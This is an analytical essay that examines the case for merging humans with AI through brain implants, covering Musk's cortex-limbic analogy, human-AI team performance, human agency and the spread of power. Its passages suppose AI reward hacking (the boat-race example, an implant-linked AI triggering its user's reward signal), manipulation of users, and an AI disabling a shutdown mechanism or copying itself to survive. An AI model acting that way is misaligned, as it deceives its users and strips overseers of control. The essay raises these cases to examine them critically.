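The reply to roon gives humans a role but weakens the case for an implant. If 20 bits are enough to direct an AI, a person can say them aloud in under two seconds, so an implant would save less than two seconds. If directing it takes millions of bits per second, a brain that works at tens of bits per second can't supply them, however fast the link is. The bandwidth premise requires a case between these two, in which people know much more about what they want than they can say and could send it quickly over a better channel.

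A faster link might help convey preferences that people struggle to put into words. Someone may dislike a plan without knowing why, and an implant that detected their reaction could alert the AI before they could explain it. Jiang thinks high-bandwidth implants could pick up many such signals, including fatigue, indecision between two actions, and emotions the person hasn't reported. An AI with these signals might become much better at guessing what its user wants.

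But people often feel a flash of reluctance about things they go on to choose, such as an operation or a tax rise, and an AI that acted on that reaction rather than on their decision would be overruling them. The AI could instead ask what they had decided, but they would then need time to think about the answer.

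## Could AI serve human drives as the cortex serves the limbic system?

A slow human could direct a much faster AI by choosing its goals, but only if the AI kept pursuing them. Musk thinks this is possible because he believes the human cortex already serves the limbic system in a similar way.

Musk begins with the limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain, which he treats as the source of impulses such as hunger, anger and lust. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is far cleverer, yet he thinks most of its effort goes on satisfying those impulses. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described a monkey brain "with a computer stuck on it" and said that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". His favourite evidence is how much thought people put into having sex without having children. He reasons that if the cortex can serve a simpler limbic system, a digital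 layer cleverer than the cortex might serve both.

Musk has used this comparison since at least 2016. ScienceAlert reported that he said that year that a digital layer could work with a person as the cortex works with the limbic system. In April 2017 he tweeted that his aspiration for Neuralink was "to avoid AI becoming other". *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack* (Shen, 2017) connected this remark with the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Musk told Urban of Wait But Why that in a close enough symbiosis, the AI would be you, and it would relate to your cortex as your cortex relates to your limbic system.

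Musk's example of the cortex serving the simpler limbic system is the only part of the case for merging that explains why a smarter system would keep serving a less smart one. A fast link would let a person send instructions to a superintelligence, but wouldn't give it any reason to follow them. Humans don't take orders from chimpanzees, and a better way of talking to chimpanzees probably wouldn't change that. In 2019 Musk said only that the cortex example left "room for optimism", and he put the chance that Neuralink would let people merge with AI at "above zero percent".

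### Humans as a "source of will"

In August 2024, Lex Fridman asked Musk what use humans would be to a superintelligent species. Musk answered with the analogy, suggesting that humans might be a "source of will". An impulse would start in the limbic system, pass through the cortex and go on to the person's computers. In a benign future, he said, the AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

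That differs from the arrangement he described to Urban, in which the AI served the cortex. If a woman on a diet wanted cake at midnight, an AI that served her cortex would remind her of the diet, while one that served her limbic system would order the cake. People also use the cortex to judge laws, budgets and plans, so an AI that served only the limbic system would leave out the part of a person most useful for governing.

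A house cat is also a source of will. When it cries, its much cleverer owner feeds it. The owner may try hard to make the cat happy but still runs the house. So the future that Musk called benign in 2024 could be the one he had hoped to avoid in 2016.

Fridman objected that human will involves more than simple urges, since people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk thought the desire for power was limbic too, and said that not everybody wants to relieve suffering. He then mentioned a more cerebral goal of his own, understanding the universe, and hoped that AI would share it. This was the mission of his AI company, xAI, and its chatbot, Grok. But an AI with that mission would have got it from the company that trained it. A person with an implant would at best be a second source of the AI's goals, and Musk didn't say whose goals would prevail if the person's conflicted with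 the company's.

### MacLean's three brains

Musk's picture of the brain comes from the work of the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who coined the term "limbic system" in 1952 (Rajmohan and Mohandas, 2007, *The limbic system*). MacLean later proposed the "triune brain", in which humans have a reptilian brain at the bottom, an early mammalian one (the limbic system) around it, and a recent mammalian one (the cortex) on top. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes his description of these as "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory. Urban used MacLean's diagram to explain the brain to his readers. Musk's version has only two biological layers, and he told Fridman that even reptiles have the limbic layer, which MacLean attributed only to mammals.

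Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, criticise two beliefs behind this picture: that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones, and that the newer structures gave animals new and more complex abilities, such as language. Introductory psychology textbooks often teach both, but Cesario and colleagues write that neurobiologists rejected them long ago, and that people who study the evolution of nervous systems are unanimous in rejecting them.

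Steffen and colleagues compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout with different proportions rather than a new organ added to one. All vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, and species differ mainly in how large each region is. The regions also don't divide the work as neatly as MacLean thought. Emotional responses involve the cortex and the brainstem as well as the limbic system. The hippocampus, a standard part of the limbic system, is mainly important for memory. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* adds that emotion contributes to sophisticated abilities, such as making social decisions and working out what other people think.

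Steffen and colleagues say that "limbic system" is no longer commonly used to describe how the brain works, but some researchers still defend the term. Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, call the popular story about a "lizard brain" utterly false. Yet when they compared 182 mammal species, they found that those with large limbic structures for their brain size tended to have a small neocortex (the main part of the cortex), and vice versa. In the nine-banded armadillo, for example, the hippocampus is twice as large as expected and the neocortex is 2.8 times smaller.

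Imam and colleagues attribute this to how the two systems handle information. Much of the neocortex is laid out like a map, so that neighbouring points on the skin or in the visual field activate neighbouring cells. Smell and memory rely on more scattered connections. The researchers trained artificial neural networks on different tasks and found the same contrast. Their results support a real division between the limbic system and the neocortex, but it is a difference in wiring and doesn't imply that either controls the other.

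Musk could drop MacLean's history and still maintain that some parts of the brain set goals for others, but he would lose the precedent that makes a digital layer look like the next step. In MacLean's triune account, evolution added a cleverer layer to a finished brain, and the new layer served the ones below. If the main parts of the brain instead evolved together in all vertebrates, brain evolution provides no example of a new intelligence joining a complete mind.

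### A learning part and a steering part

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a better version of Musk's idea. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which acquires its skills and knowledge during life, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly hard-wired by the genes. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, and the steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control such things as hunger and breathing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that the learning subsystem can learn almost anything, and that the steering subsystem determines what it learns by setting goals and reward signals.

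*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* gives a deliberately oversimplified account of how this works. The cortex builds a model of the world by finding patterns in sensory input, then patterns in those patterns. Different parts of the model come to predict different amounts of reward, and the brain favours the thoughts and actions that predict more. A child's brainstem, for instance, can respond to sugar but has no concept of a biscuit tin. Once the child has eaten a few biscuits from the tin, the cortex has learned that opening it leads to sugar, and the child starts planning how to reach it.

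The anatomy offers some support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review of recent maps of brain cells, points out that neurons are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons, but mostly repeats the same types. The review proposes that a general learning machine can grow by copying a standard unit, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own special circuit. This is an interpretation of the cell maps, and other explanations may also fit them.

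The same review compares the steering part to the scoring rule of AlphaZero, a chess program. The rule checks for checkmate and gives the winner +1 and the loser −1. It contains no strategy, yet AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level by pursuing that score. So Musk is right that a very intelligent system can pursue goals set by a very simple one.

Byrnes's division also corrects Musk's picture in two ways. It puts the amygdala, perhaps the best-known limbic structure, in the learning part with the cortex, so the boundary isn't where Musk draws it. The review also counts compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives, which would have given Musk a better answer to Fridman. If a wish to relieve suffering is also partly innate, an AI that served human drives would need to do more than supply food and sex.

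But AlphaZero's scoring rule steers the program only because the program was trained to score well under it. If engineers connected the rule by a very fast cable to a different program, one they had trained to lose, that program would go on losing, because connecting a system to the source of a goal doesn't give the system that goal.

### What ties the cortex to the drives

At least three things keep the cortex working for the drives, and an AI system in a data centre would lack most of them.

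Signals from the steering part of the brain shape what the cortex learns, and they also matter when people make decisions. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that combines emotional signals with reasoning. These patients could still reason, but they became very bad at making decisions in their own lives. *Do We Still Need Scientists?* (Barak, 2026) uses them to argue that the cortex can't work out by itself what is worth pursuing.

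An AI company, by contrast, usually trains its model before a customer starts using it, with rewards the company chooses. In Byrnes's terms, the company supplies the steering. Urban describes Musk's tertiary layer as a customised AI system in the cloud. Customising could teach a model that its user prefers short answers or dislikes flying, but the model's main goals would still come from the company's training. If the same model also served ten million other people, their wishes would often conflict with the user's, and the company would decide how the model handled the conflict.

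Second, the cortex and the drives develop together. A baby feels hunger and wants to be held long before it can plan, so its planning develops around these needs. The drives also change as the cortex learns, for example at puberty. An AI would already have most of its abilities when it was connected to an adult's brain. *Alignment as Neural Integration*, a 2026 post that defends the idea of AI as a new cognitive layer, calls today's alignment methods "bolted-on" for this reason and predicts that the resulting values will be brittle. It cites Damasio's patients in support, but they are better evidence that a brain needs the connection between cortex and drives than that a connection made late is bound to fail.

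Third, the cortex and the drives share a body. If the cortex ignores hunger for too long, it dies with the body. A reader who commented on *Alignment as Neural Integration* made this objection and added that a superintelligence might be able to run a civilisation without humans. An AI in a data centre would keep running after any one of its users died, and it would need people only while they maintained its power supply and chips.

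Engineers could try to create a shared fate artificially, perhaps by designing an AI that shut down permanently when its user's heart stopped. That would give the AI a reason to keep the user alive, but not to do what the user wanted. For example, it might prefer that the user never leave the house. A capable AI that wanted to survive would also have a strong reason to disable the mechanism or copy itself elsewhere.

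### Dieting, contraception and drugs

Even with all three ties in place, the cortex doesn't always do what the drives demand. Inverse's *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. superintelligence to the brain* reports the 2019 interview as if the cortex tried to control the limbic system. That reverses what Musk said, but it fits the experience of dieters, who stay hungry on purpose, sometimes for months. Urban goes further and calls gaining control over the limbic system "the definition of maturity".

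A defender of the analogy could say that dieters are serving other drives, such as the desire for approval or the fear of illness. That may well be true, and it fits Byrnes's account. But the cortex still overrides hunger, because it predicts that being thin or healthy will be worth more. If an AI served people in the same way, it would weigh their wishes against one another and choose which to satisfy. People might get much of what they wanted without being in control.

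Couples who use contraception satisfy the desire for sex while preventing the pregnancies that explain why the desire evolved. Some also long for a baby but have decided they can't afford one yet, so they are overriding a drive as well. Musk cites sex without procreation as evidence that the cortex obeys the limbic system, but it is equally good evidence that a clever system can satisfy a drive while defeating its purpose. An AI tasked with relieving someone's loneliness might similarly use a charming chatbot, which could do it faster than friends.

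People have also found ways to change the drives themselves. Many now take drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1 to lose weight, and *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* discusses their success against addiction. Hundreds of cell populations in the steering part have receptors for these drugs. Someone who takes one is using science, a product of the cortex, to reduce an appetite that willpower couldn't control. Likewise, it might be easier for an AI with a two-way implant to change what its user wants than to provide it.

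### Could an AI learn from a person's own reward signals?

A defender might concede that connection alone wouldn't make a superintelligence serve people, and propose to build the missing tie. An implant would read a person's reward signals, and the AI would learn from them much as the cortex does. This is close to Pugnet's hope that brain interfaces will supply a "training signal" from which AI learns human values directly. Musk told Fridman in 2019 that the machine would have to do nearly all the adjusting, because it is far more malleable than a brain. An AI that adjusted to one person over many years would have something like the first tie and part of the second.

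This is the most promising version of the analogy, because it copies how the cortex comes to serve the drives instead of assuming that the AI would serve them. But it would be very hard to carry out.

The implant would have to record the right signals. The hypothalamus and brainstem lie far deeper than the few millimetres that cortical implants such as Neuralink's reach. Surgeons can place electrodes much deeper, but these regions contain hundreds of small specialised circuits, and some of their cell types number only a few thousand neurons. There may be no single place where an electrode could read how good something is for the person as a whole. Engineers might do better to record the signals that these regions send to the rest of the brain, but they would then have to work out what each signal was about.

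They would also have to stop the AI from cheating. In one case, an AI that was supposed to win a boat race learned to spin in circles because collecting power-ups earned more points than finishing. People do something similar when they eat refined sugar, which satisfies an appetite that evolved for nourishing food. An AI trained to raise a person's reward signal could do so by giving them things all day that satisfy their appetites without doing them good. If its implant could also write to the brain, the AI might trigger the reward signal directly, and it would then control the signal that was supposed to control it. Researchers have made rodents thirsty or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering part, and stimulation in the midbrain and hypothalamus has made human patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity.

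Reward signals are least informative about the decisions for which people would most need a superintelligence to act in their interests. Nobody has an innate reaction to a change in pension law. People react only once they understand how the change would affect them or others, and a superintelligence could produce plans that no human understood. An appealing summary might please the user, and the implant would then record pleasure even if the plan was bad.

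Barak suggests a partial remedy for this. He thinks a chat window only transmits messages, whereas the brain's anterior cingulate cortex detects when feelings and reasoning disagree and keeps the conflict open. A comparable interface for AI would record its user's values and earlier positions, point out where the AI's advice departed from them, and slow down when the stakes were high. Barak says nobody has fully built such a system. It might help a user catch the bad plan behind the good summary, but only if somebody could tell that the plan was bad. It could also run as ordinary software.

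The training would also have to affect what the AI pursues, not only what it knows. An AI could learn to predict someone's reward signals almost perfectly and use the predictions to manipulate that person, as a con artist uses a good sense of what a victim wants. Making an AI care about the wants it can predict is a large part of the alignment problem, and cleaner data from the brain wouldn't solve it.

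*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* warns that the hardware for such schemes may not be ready before AI reaches human-level general intelligence. In that case, developers would be trying to retrain a system that already had goals from its earlier training and might be capable enough to resist.

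## Would the human in a merged pair still make the decisions?

An AI could learn what its user wants and still make decisions without the user. The agency premise is that the human's goals continue to guide what a merged pair does. This is easier to test if we separate three roles the human might play.

Suppose a woman who runs a malaria charity has an implant that connects her to an AI. She might set the goal, such as saving as many children's lives as possible. She might approve or veto actions, so that no grant goes out until she agrees. Or she might only feel in charge, because whatever the AI chose would seem to her like her own idea.

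Suppose a merged pair awards grants. If the human sets the goal and never looks at the grants, she still has a good deal of control, provided the AI pursues the goal she meant. She may have less control than she appears to if she approves every grant but the AI draws up the shortlist. She has no control if she only feels in charge. The agency premise requires her at least to set the goals.

### Do people improve an AI's decisions?

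Employers and users would have a good reason to keep people involved if human judgement improved the AI's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual scores vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

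The pair's performance depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When the human was better alone, the pair outperformed the human by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with the work of a research team that gave people the same kind of help on different tasks. The AI was equally accurate on the two tasks below, but people were more accurate on one than on the other.

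| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, the human made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it don't.

Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and most used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Pairs beat humans alone by 0.53, based on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They fell short of the better partner by 0.35, based on the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers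 checked only small samples, so the data may contain mistakes. Still, stronger AI hasn't removed the loss. The new estimate of the loss is somewhat larger than the old one, though their margins of error overlap.

Pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is roughly what Licklider proposed in 1960. This is only a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that people contribute more when they have their own part of the task than when they second-guess the AI.

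Some encouraging results come from comparing people with and without AI help. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, cites a randomised trial of 70 clinicians in which an AI second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%, while the clinicians kept responsibility. This comparison doesn't show whether the clinicians improved on what the AI would have done by itself.

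### The cost of overruling a better judge

Suppose an AI answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and a human answers 80. The human replaces 20 of the AI's answers with their own, without knowing which ones are wrong. The AI's remaining 80 answers are still right 95% of the time, and the 20 replacements are right 80% of the time:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 76% + 16% = 92%

The human has made the pair three points worse than the AI alone. They could do better by choosing which answers to replace. Since they will get 16 of their 20 replacements right, the pair beats the AI alone only if those 20 include all five of the AI's mistakes, and then it scores 96%, a gain of one point. If they include four, the pair matches the AI's score.

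A veto becomes harder to use well as the AI gets better. If the AI is right 99% of the time, it makes one mistake in 100 answers. If the human still replaces 20 answers, the pair scores at most 96%, even if the human catches the mistake. To improve on the AI, the human would have to catch that mistake while replacing no more than four answers.

All this applies to questions with a right answer, and many of the decisions people care about most don't have one. Suppose the AI recommends spending the charity's money where it will save the most children, but the director wants to spend some of it in a war zone that other charities avoid. She may know that fewer children will survive as a result. She has changed the AI's goal, and no accuracy score can show that she was wrong to do so. So even if people could no longer usefully check an AI's answers, they would still have good reason to set its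 goals.

### What happened to human-computer teams in chess

In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which he and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, could each consult a computer. He hoped that such teams would play better chess than anyone had seen. In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Kasparov wrote that the prize money attracted strong grandmasters working with several computers at once, in an account excerpted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010).

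Two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov credited their win to their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into positions. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reprints his conclusion that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong humans who used their machines less well.

The advantage didn't last, though people still cite that tournament as a reason to expect humans to remain useful. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen saw little benefit in adding a human to the best chess programs. In a 2017 tournament open to both programs and human-computer teams, a program playing alone came first and the best team came third.

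In correspondence chess, players may use computers freely and think about a move for days. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) describes how Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd world championship with two wins and 14 draws. One win followed an apparent clerical error by his opponent, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games ended in an ordinary win. According to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, the next championship had 126 draws and no wins.

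Edwards doesn't think his computers won the title for him. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he describes the long-term manoeuvring in his games as "human inspired and directed", because computers still fall short in positions that call for distant planning. He may be right, although the most visible human contributions in his championship are clerical errors. The tournament's many draws show that the teams were evenly matched or that nearly perfect play leads to a draw, and either could be true even if the humans contributed a lot. Measuring their contribution would require a match between Edwards with his computers and the same computers running alone.

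Chess tests only how well people choose moves. The rules define winning, and programmers build chess engines to win, so a player never has to wonder whether their computer is working toward a different goal.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested how long a chain of steps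 the argument needed, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He works for the company that makes Claude, but he also had strong personal reasons to claim more of the credit.

Alpöge set the goal and chose the approach, but he could hardly have approved the proof by reading it. It runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. People can trust such a proof without following it if they have made sure it proves the theorem they meant, but no existing program can check a budget or a peace treaty this way.

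Other projects at Anthropic needed even less human input. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which humans had first proved in the 1990s, after working largely on their own for eleven days. People set the goal, and Anthropic reports that they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

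A result from the same month shows how loosely a person's goal can determine what an AI produces. Jarred Sumner asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and guided its work. Claude failed but found something new about the zeta function, which is central to the problem. Anthropic calls the finding an "unintended byproduct" of the request. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the AI as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Everyone was pleased with this surprise, but a minister who asked an AI for lower unemployment and got something else might not be.

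None of these projects needed a brain implant. They suggest that people can steer a far more capable AI by choosing which problems it works on, at least when the AI cooperates and a machine can check the result.

### How reliable is the feeling of being in charge?

Advocates of merging sometimes say that the AI's actions would feel like the user's own. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate that feeling is in a man who was paralysed in all four limbs and skilled at using a BCI. Electrodes in his motor cortex picked up his attempt to make one of four hand movements, such as opening or closing his hand. Software worked out which movement he intended, and a sleeve on his arm stimulated the muscles to carry it out.

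The researchers sometimes made the sleeve produce the opposite of the movement he intended. They also hid his hand and showed him a virtual one, which might make either movement. After each attempt they asked, "Was it you who generated the movement?"

When he both felt and saw the movement he had intended, he consistently said the movement was his, and when both were wrong he consistently said it was not. When only one hand, real or virtual, moved as he intended, his answers varied, and it made little difference which hand it was. These answers were correlated with the timing of a brain rhythm of about eight cycles a second, most strongly about a quarter of a second before the movement began. His brain activity before there was any movement to judge therefore helped to predict his answer.

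So he sometimes felt he had made a movement when his real hand had done the opposite of what he intended, and sometimes felt he had not made one that his hand had carried out correctly. Bertoni and colleagues found a similar relationship between brain rhythms and the sense of agency in healthy people using a BCI that recorded from the scalp.

This study looked at small hand movements, and the man judged well whenever his senses agreed, so it doesn't show that people have no idea what they are doing. But the brain seems to recognize its own actions partly by comparing what it expected with what it observed, and a merged AI could influence both. If the charity's AI chose a grant and then showed the director a summary that fitted her expectations, she might well feel that she had made the decision.

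BCI users may also have less evidence than other people for judging whether an action was their own. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) trained people to move a robotic hand by imagining movements. They point out that such devices give users less control than normal movement does, and none of the usual sensations from the body. People without a BCI can also lose track of where their ideas came from. In *Feels like thinking*, Requarth (2026) warns that writers and scholars who insist that their ideas are their own, and not an AI's, may be unable to tell whose they are.

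### When the device changes the wish

Even if the pair acts on the human's wishes, a device that can write to the brain might change those wishes.

Doctors already treat some severe illnesses with stimulators that send current deep into the brain. In *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash* (2014), Mantione, Figee and Denys describe a man who received one for obsessive-compulsive disorder, with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. He had been a fan of the Rolling Stones and the Beatles, but some months after the treatment began he became devoted to Johnny Cash. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is only one patient, and his taste could have changed for other reasons, but it seemed to depend on the stimulation.

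The stimulator altered how rewarding things felt, and his taste in music changed with it, though nobody had intended that. What a person wants depends on brain activity, which a stimulator changes directly, without giving the person a reason they could consider and reject.

The user may not notice, because they have to judge the new desire with the same brain that the device has altered. People who wonder whether a desire is really theirs usually ask whether it feels right and whether they can think of reasons for it. If a device made someone love Johnny Cash, that love would pass both tests, since the songs would sound wonderful and the person could easily say what they liked about them. If the change came gradually over months, it might never seem odd.

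This makes it dangerous to measure a merged AI's success by how satisfied its user is. Suppose the charity's director worries about large grants and wants to read the details before approving them. The AI could earn her approval by making better grants or by making her worry less. In the second case, she would approve grants more quickly, say she was happy with the arrangement, and sincerely believe she had learned to trust the AI.

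A defender could fairly reply that people often change their wishes on purpose. A patient who takes an antidepressant hopes to want things again, and few people would call that a loss of control. But the patient chose the change beforehand, knows its cause, and can discuss it with a doctor who isn't taking the drug. A merged person could have similar protection if they wrote down their important wishes before the operation, let people they trusted compare these with their later wishes, and spent regular periods with the writing function switched off. But someone whose wishes had already changed might see no point in switching it off. A read-only device, which Altman has said he might prefer, would avoid this danger, although an AI could still persuade its user through a screen.

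### Why decisions move to the faster partner

Someone who kept their own wishes could still give away their decisions a few at a time. If the charity's board learned that the director's vetoes had lowered the accuracy of its malaria forecasts from 95% to 92%, it would sensibly ask her to overrule the AI less often. Donors would also notice that a rival charity that had already stopped checking forecasts was saving more children for the same money.

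Speed has the same effect. If the AI makes 2,000 decisions a day, a director who works eight hours without a break has about 14 seconds to review each one. She can delay the decisions, approve most of them without reading them, or review only the important ones. She would probably choose the last option, but only the AI would have time to identify which decisions are important.

A brain implant would save her little of that time, because she would spend most of it thinking. It might also speed up the handover, because people would ask her to approve more decisions if each approval took one thought instead of a signature.

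Competition puts less pressure on the human's choice of goals. A charity can let a human decide that it should save children without falling behind at saving them. But competition can eventually narrow the goals a person can keep pursuing, because some goals put people at a disadvantage. For example, a company whose owner insists on treating suppliers generously may lose to one whose AI pursues only profit.

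### Directors, rulers and their cleverer subordinates

Company boards and presidents direct people who know far more than they do, so a human might be able to direct a superintelligence without understanding most of its work.

This is the best argument for the agency premise, and it is right about the role a human should aim for. Good directors set goals, choose the people who will pursue them and judge the results, and they rarely try to approve everything. But this depends on several conditions that have little to do with how quickly directors and staff communicate.

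A board can ask an outside auditor to check its finance chief's figures, and the auditor is about as clever as the finance chief. It can also dismiss an executive and hire another. The executive has a reputation to protect, could go to prison for fraud, and usually can't do much with the company's money without other people's cooperation. However skilfully the executive flatters the directors, they also spend time away from the executive and talk to other people.

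When these conditions fail, subordinates do take over. In the Frankish kingdom of the seventh and eighth centuries, officials called mayors of the palace gradually took charge of the army and the royal lands while the kings kept their title. By 751, others had been making the decisions for so long that the king had very little power left. That year one of the mayors, Pepin the Short, deposed the last of these kings and took the crown.

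A person could try to recreate the board's conditions with AI by having a second AI, from a different company, audit the first. They could keep the power to replace either one, and reserve a few decisions, such as any change to the goals, for themselves and other people to discuss without AI help. The arrangement would fail if the two AIs colluded, or if nobody could understand their disagreements. But it would give a human some means of steering a more capable partner through a keyboard, without merging with it.

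A merger in Musk's sense would make several of these conditions harder to meet. Directors can dismiss an executive because the executive is a separate person, whereas Musk wants the AI to be part of its user. Removing it might require brain surgery and take away abilities the user had come to rely on. An auditor would have to examine the user as well as the AI, since either might have changed the other. And if the implant could write to the brain, the AI could adjust how much the user trusted it.

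## Would merging spread power over AI among many people?

Even if people who merge with AI stay in charge of it, everyone else would be at the mercy of the first person to merge if no one else did. Musk therefore wants billions of people to merge so that they can keep one another in check.

Wait But Why presents spreading power over AI among many people as an extension of democracy. Musk told Urban that a wise philosopher king would be fine, but that most dictators are "quite horrible". People put up with democracy's mediocrity because it protects them from the worst rulers. Musk regards AI as the ultimate power, so he wants to be cautious with it too. He gave the example of Superman, who comes from the planet Krypton and is far stronger than anyone on Earth. Musk said it would be great if everyone came from Krypton, but a single Superman with "the personality of Hitler" would be a problem.

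Urban adds that people who can think with AI can also defend themselves with it, so a would-be tyrant would face millions of capable opponents. He thinks humans would also be less likely to lose control of AI altogether, because the AIs would serve many people and have many different goals.

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI on similar reasoning. Urban compares advanced AI to a magic wand that lets its owner stop anyone else from making one. OpenAI planned to publish its discoveries so that when the first wand worked, thousands of other people would have nearly finished theirs. Urban admits that this would help bad people too, and calls it a serious concern. But OpenAI later became a for-profit company that sells access to its best models and keeps their inner workings secret.

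For merging to spread power in the way Musk hopes, at least four things have to be true:

1. Nearly everyone who wants to merge can do so.
2. The merged pairs are roughly equal in ability.
3. People control the AI they have merged with.
4. Defence keeps up with attack.

### Who would get to merge?

In July 2026 Torres argued that the rich would keep the merger for themselves. Technology billionaires live in gated communities, build bunkers and want to move to Mars, so Torres expects them to treat a digital existence as another escape from everyone else. Torres is writing mainly about uploading, where whoever owns the computers decides which minds run on them. The argument is weaker for implants and wearable devices, because a company can usually earn more by selling to billions of people than by selling to a few.

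Mobile phones are the obvious precedent, since they began as expensive equipment for business people and reached most of the world within a few decades. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that people in fast-growing countries are often more optimistic about technology because they remember what they couldn't do before they had phones. Merge Labs wants its interfaces to be "accessible for broad use" too, as Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Merge Labs*.

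A headband could spread like a phone, but an implant probably couldn't. Factories make more than a million phones a day, while every implant needs an operating theatre and staff to look after the patient, even if a robot inserts the electrodes. At a million operations a week, reaching 8 billion people would take about 150 years.

Phones are also a discouraging precedent for sharing power. Billions of people now have one, but most smartphones run software from either Apple or Google, and those two companies decide much of what the phones can do.

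### Would the pairs be equally powerful?

Two people with identical implants could still have very different abilities, because most of the thinking would happen on chips in a data centre. If one person could afford 10,000 times as many chips as the other, they might have a much better AI, or 10,000 copies of the same one.

Even a small difference in ability might grow. Buterin points out that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Suppose one AI has an ability of 11 and another has 10. If both double every year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But if more capable AIs also improve faster, so that each AI's ability is squared every year, the abilities after one year are 121 and 100, and the lead is 21%. It is 46% after two years and 114% after three.

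Nobody knows whether AI will improve in this way, and rivals can copy each other's methods. But Buterin has also seen how hard it is to keep power spread out. Ethereum's users run several competing versions of its software so that a fault in one can't bring down the network. One version had a share of more than 70%, and bringing that below 45% took deliberate effort. He doubts that a balance among superintelligent AIs would maintain itself.

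The order in which people merged would also matter. If a thousand people merged ten years before everyone else, they could use that time to stop the others from catching up. Urban's magic wand gives its holder the same power, and merging doesn't remove it.

### Who would control a merged person's AI?

A merged person would depend on whoever owned the AI model, the servers it ran on and the software in the device. Any of these owners could raise the price, change how the AI behaved or cut the person off, so merged people wouldn't be much of a check on the owners.

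Musk controls both Neuralink and the company that develops the chatbot Grok. In October 2026, Neuralink showed a patient using its brain implant with Grok, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了*, 2026). Kenneth, who has had the paralysing disease ALS for seven years, imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. The implant turned this into a command, and a Grok agent took over his computer and opened YouTube.

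This is wonderful for Kenneth, but it also moves decisions from him to the software. A patient who moves a cursor by thought chooses every click, while one who uses an agent supplies a single sentence and the AI works out the steps. If millions of healthy people used the same arrangement, one man's companies would both interpret what they wanted and carry it out.

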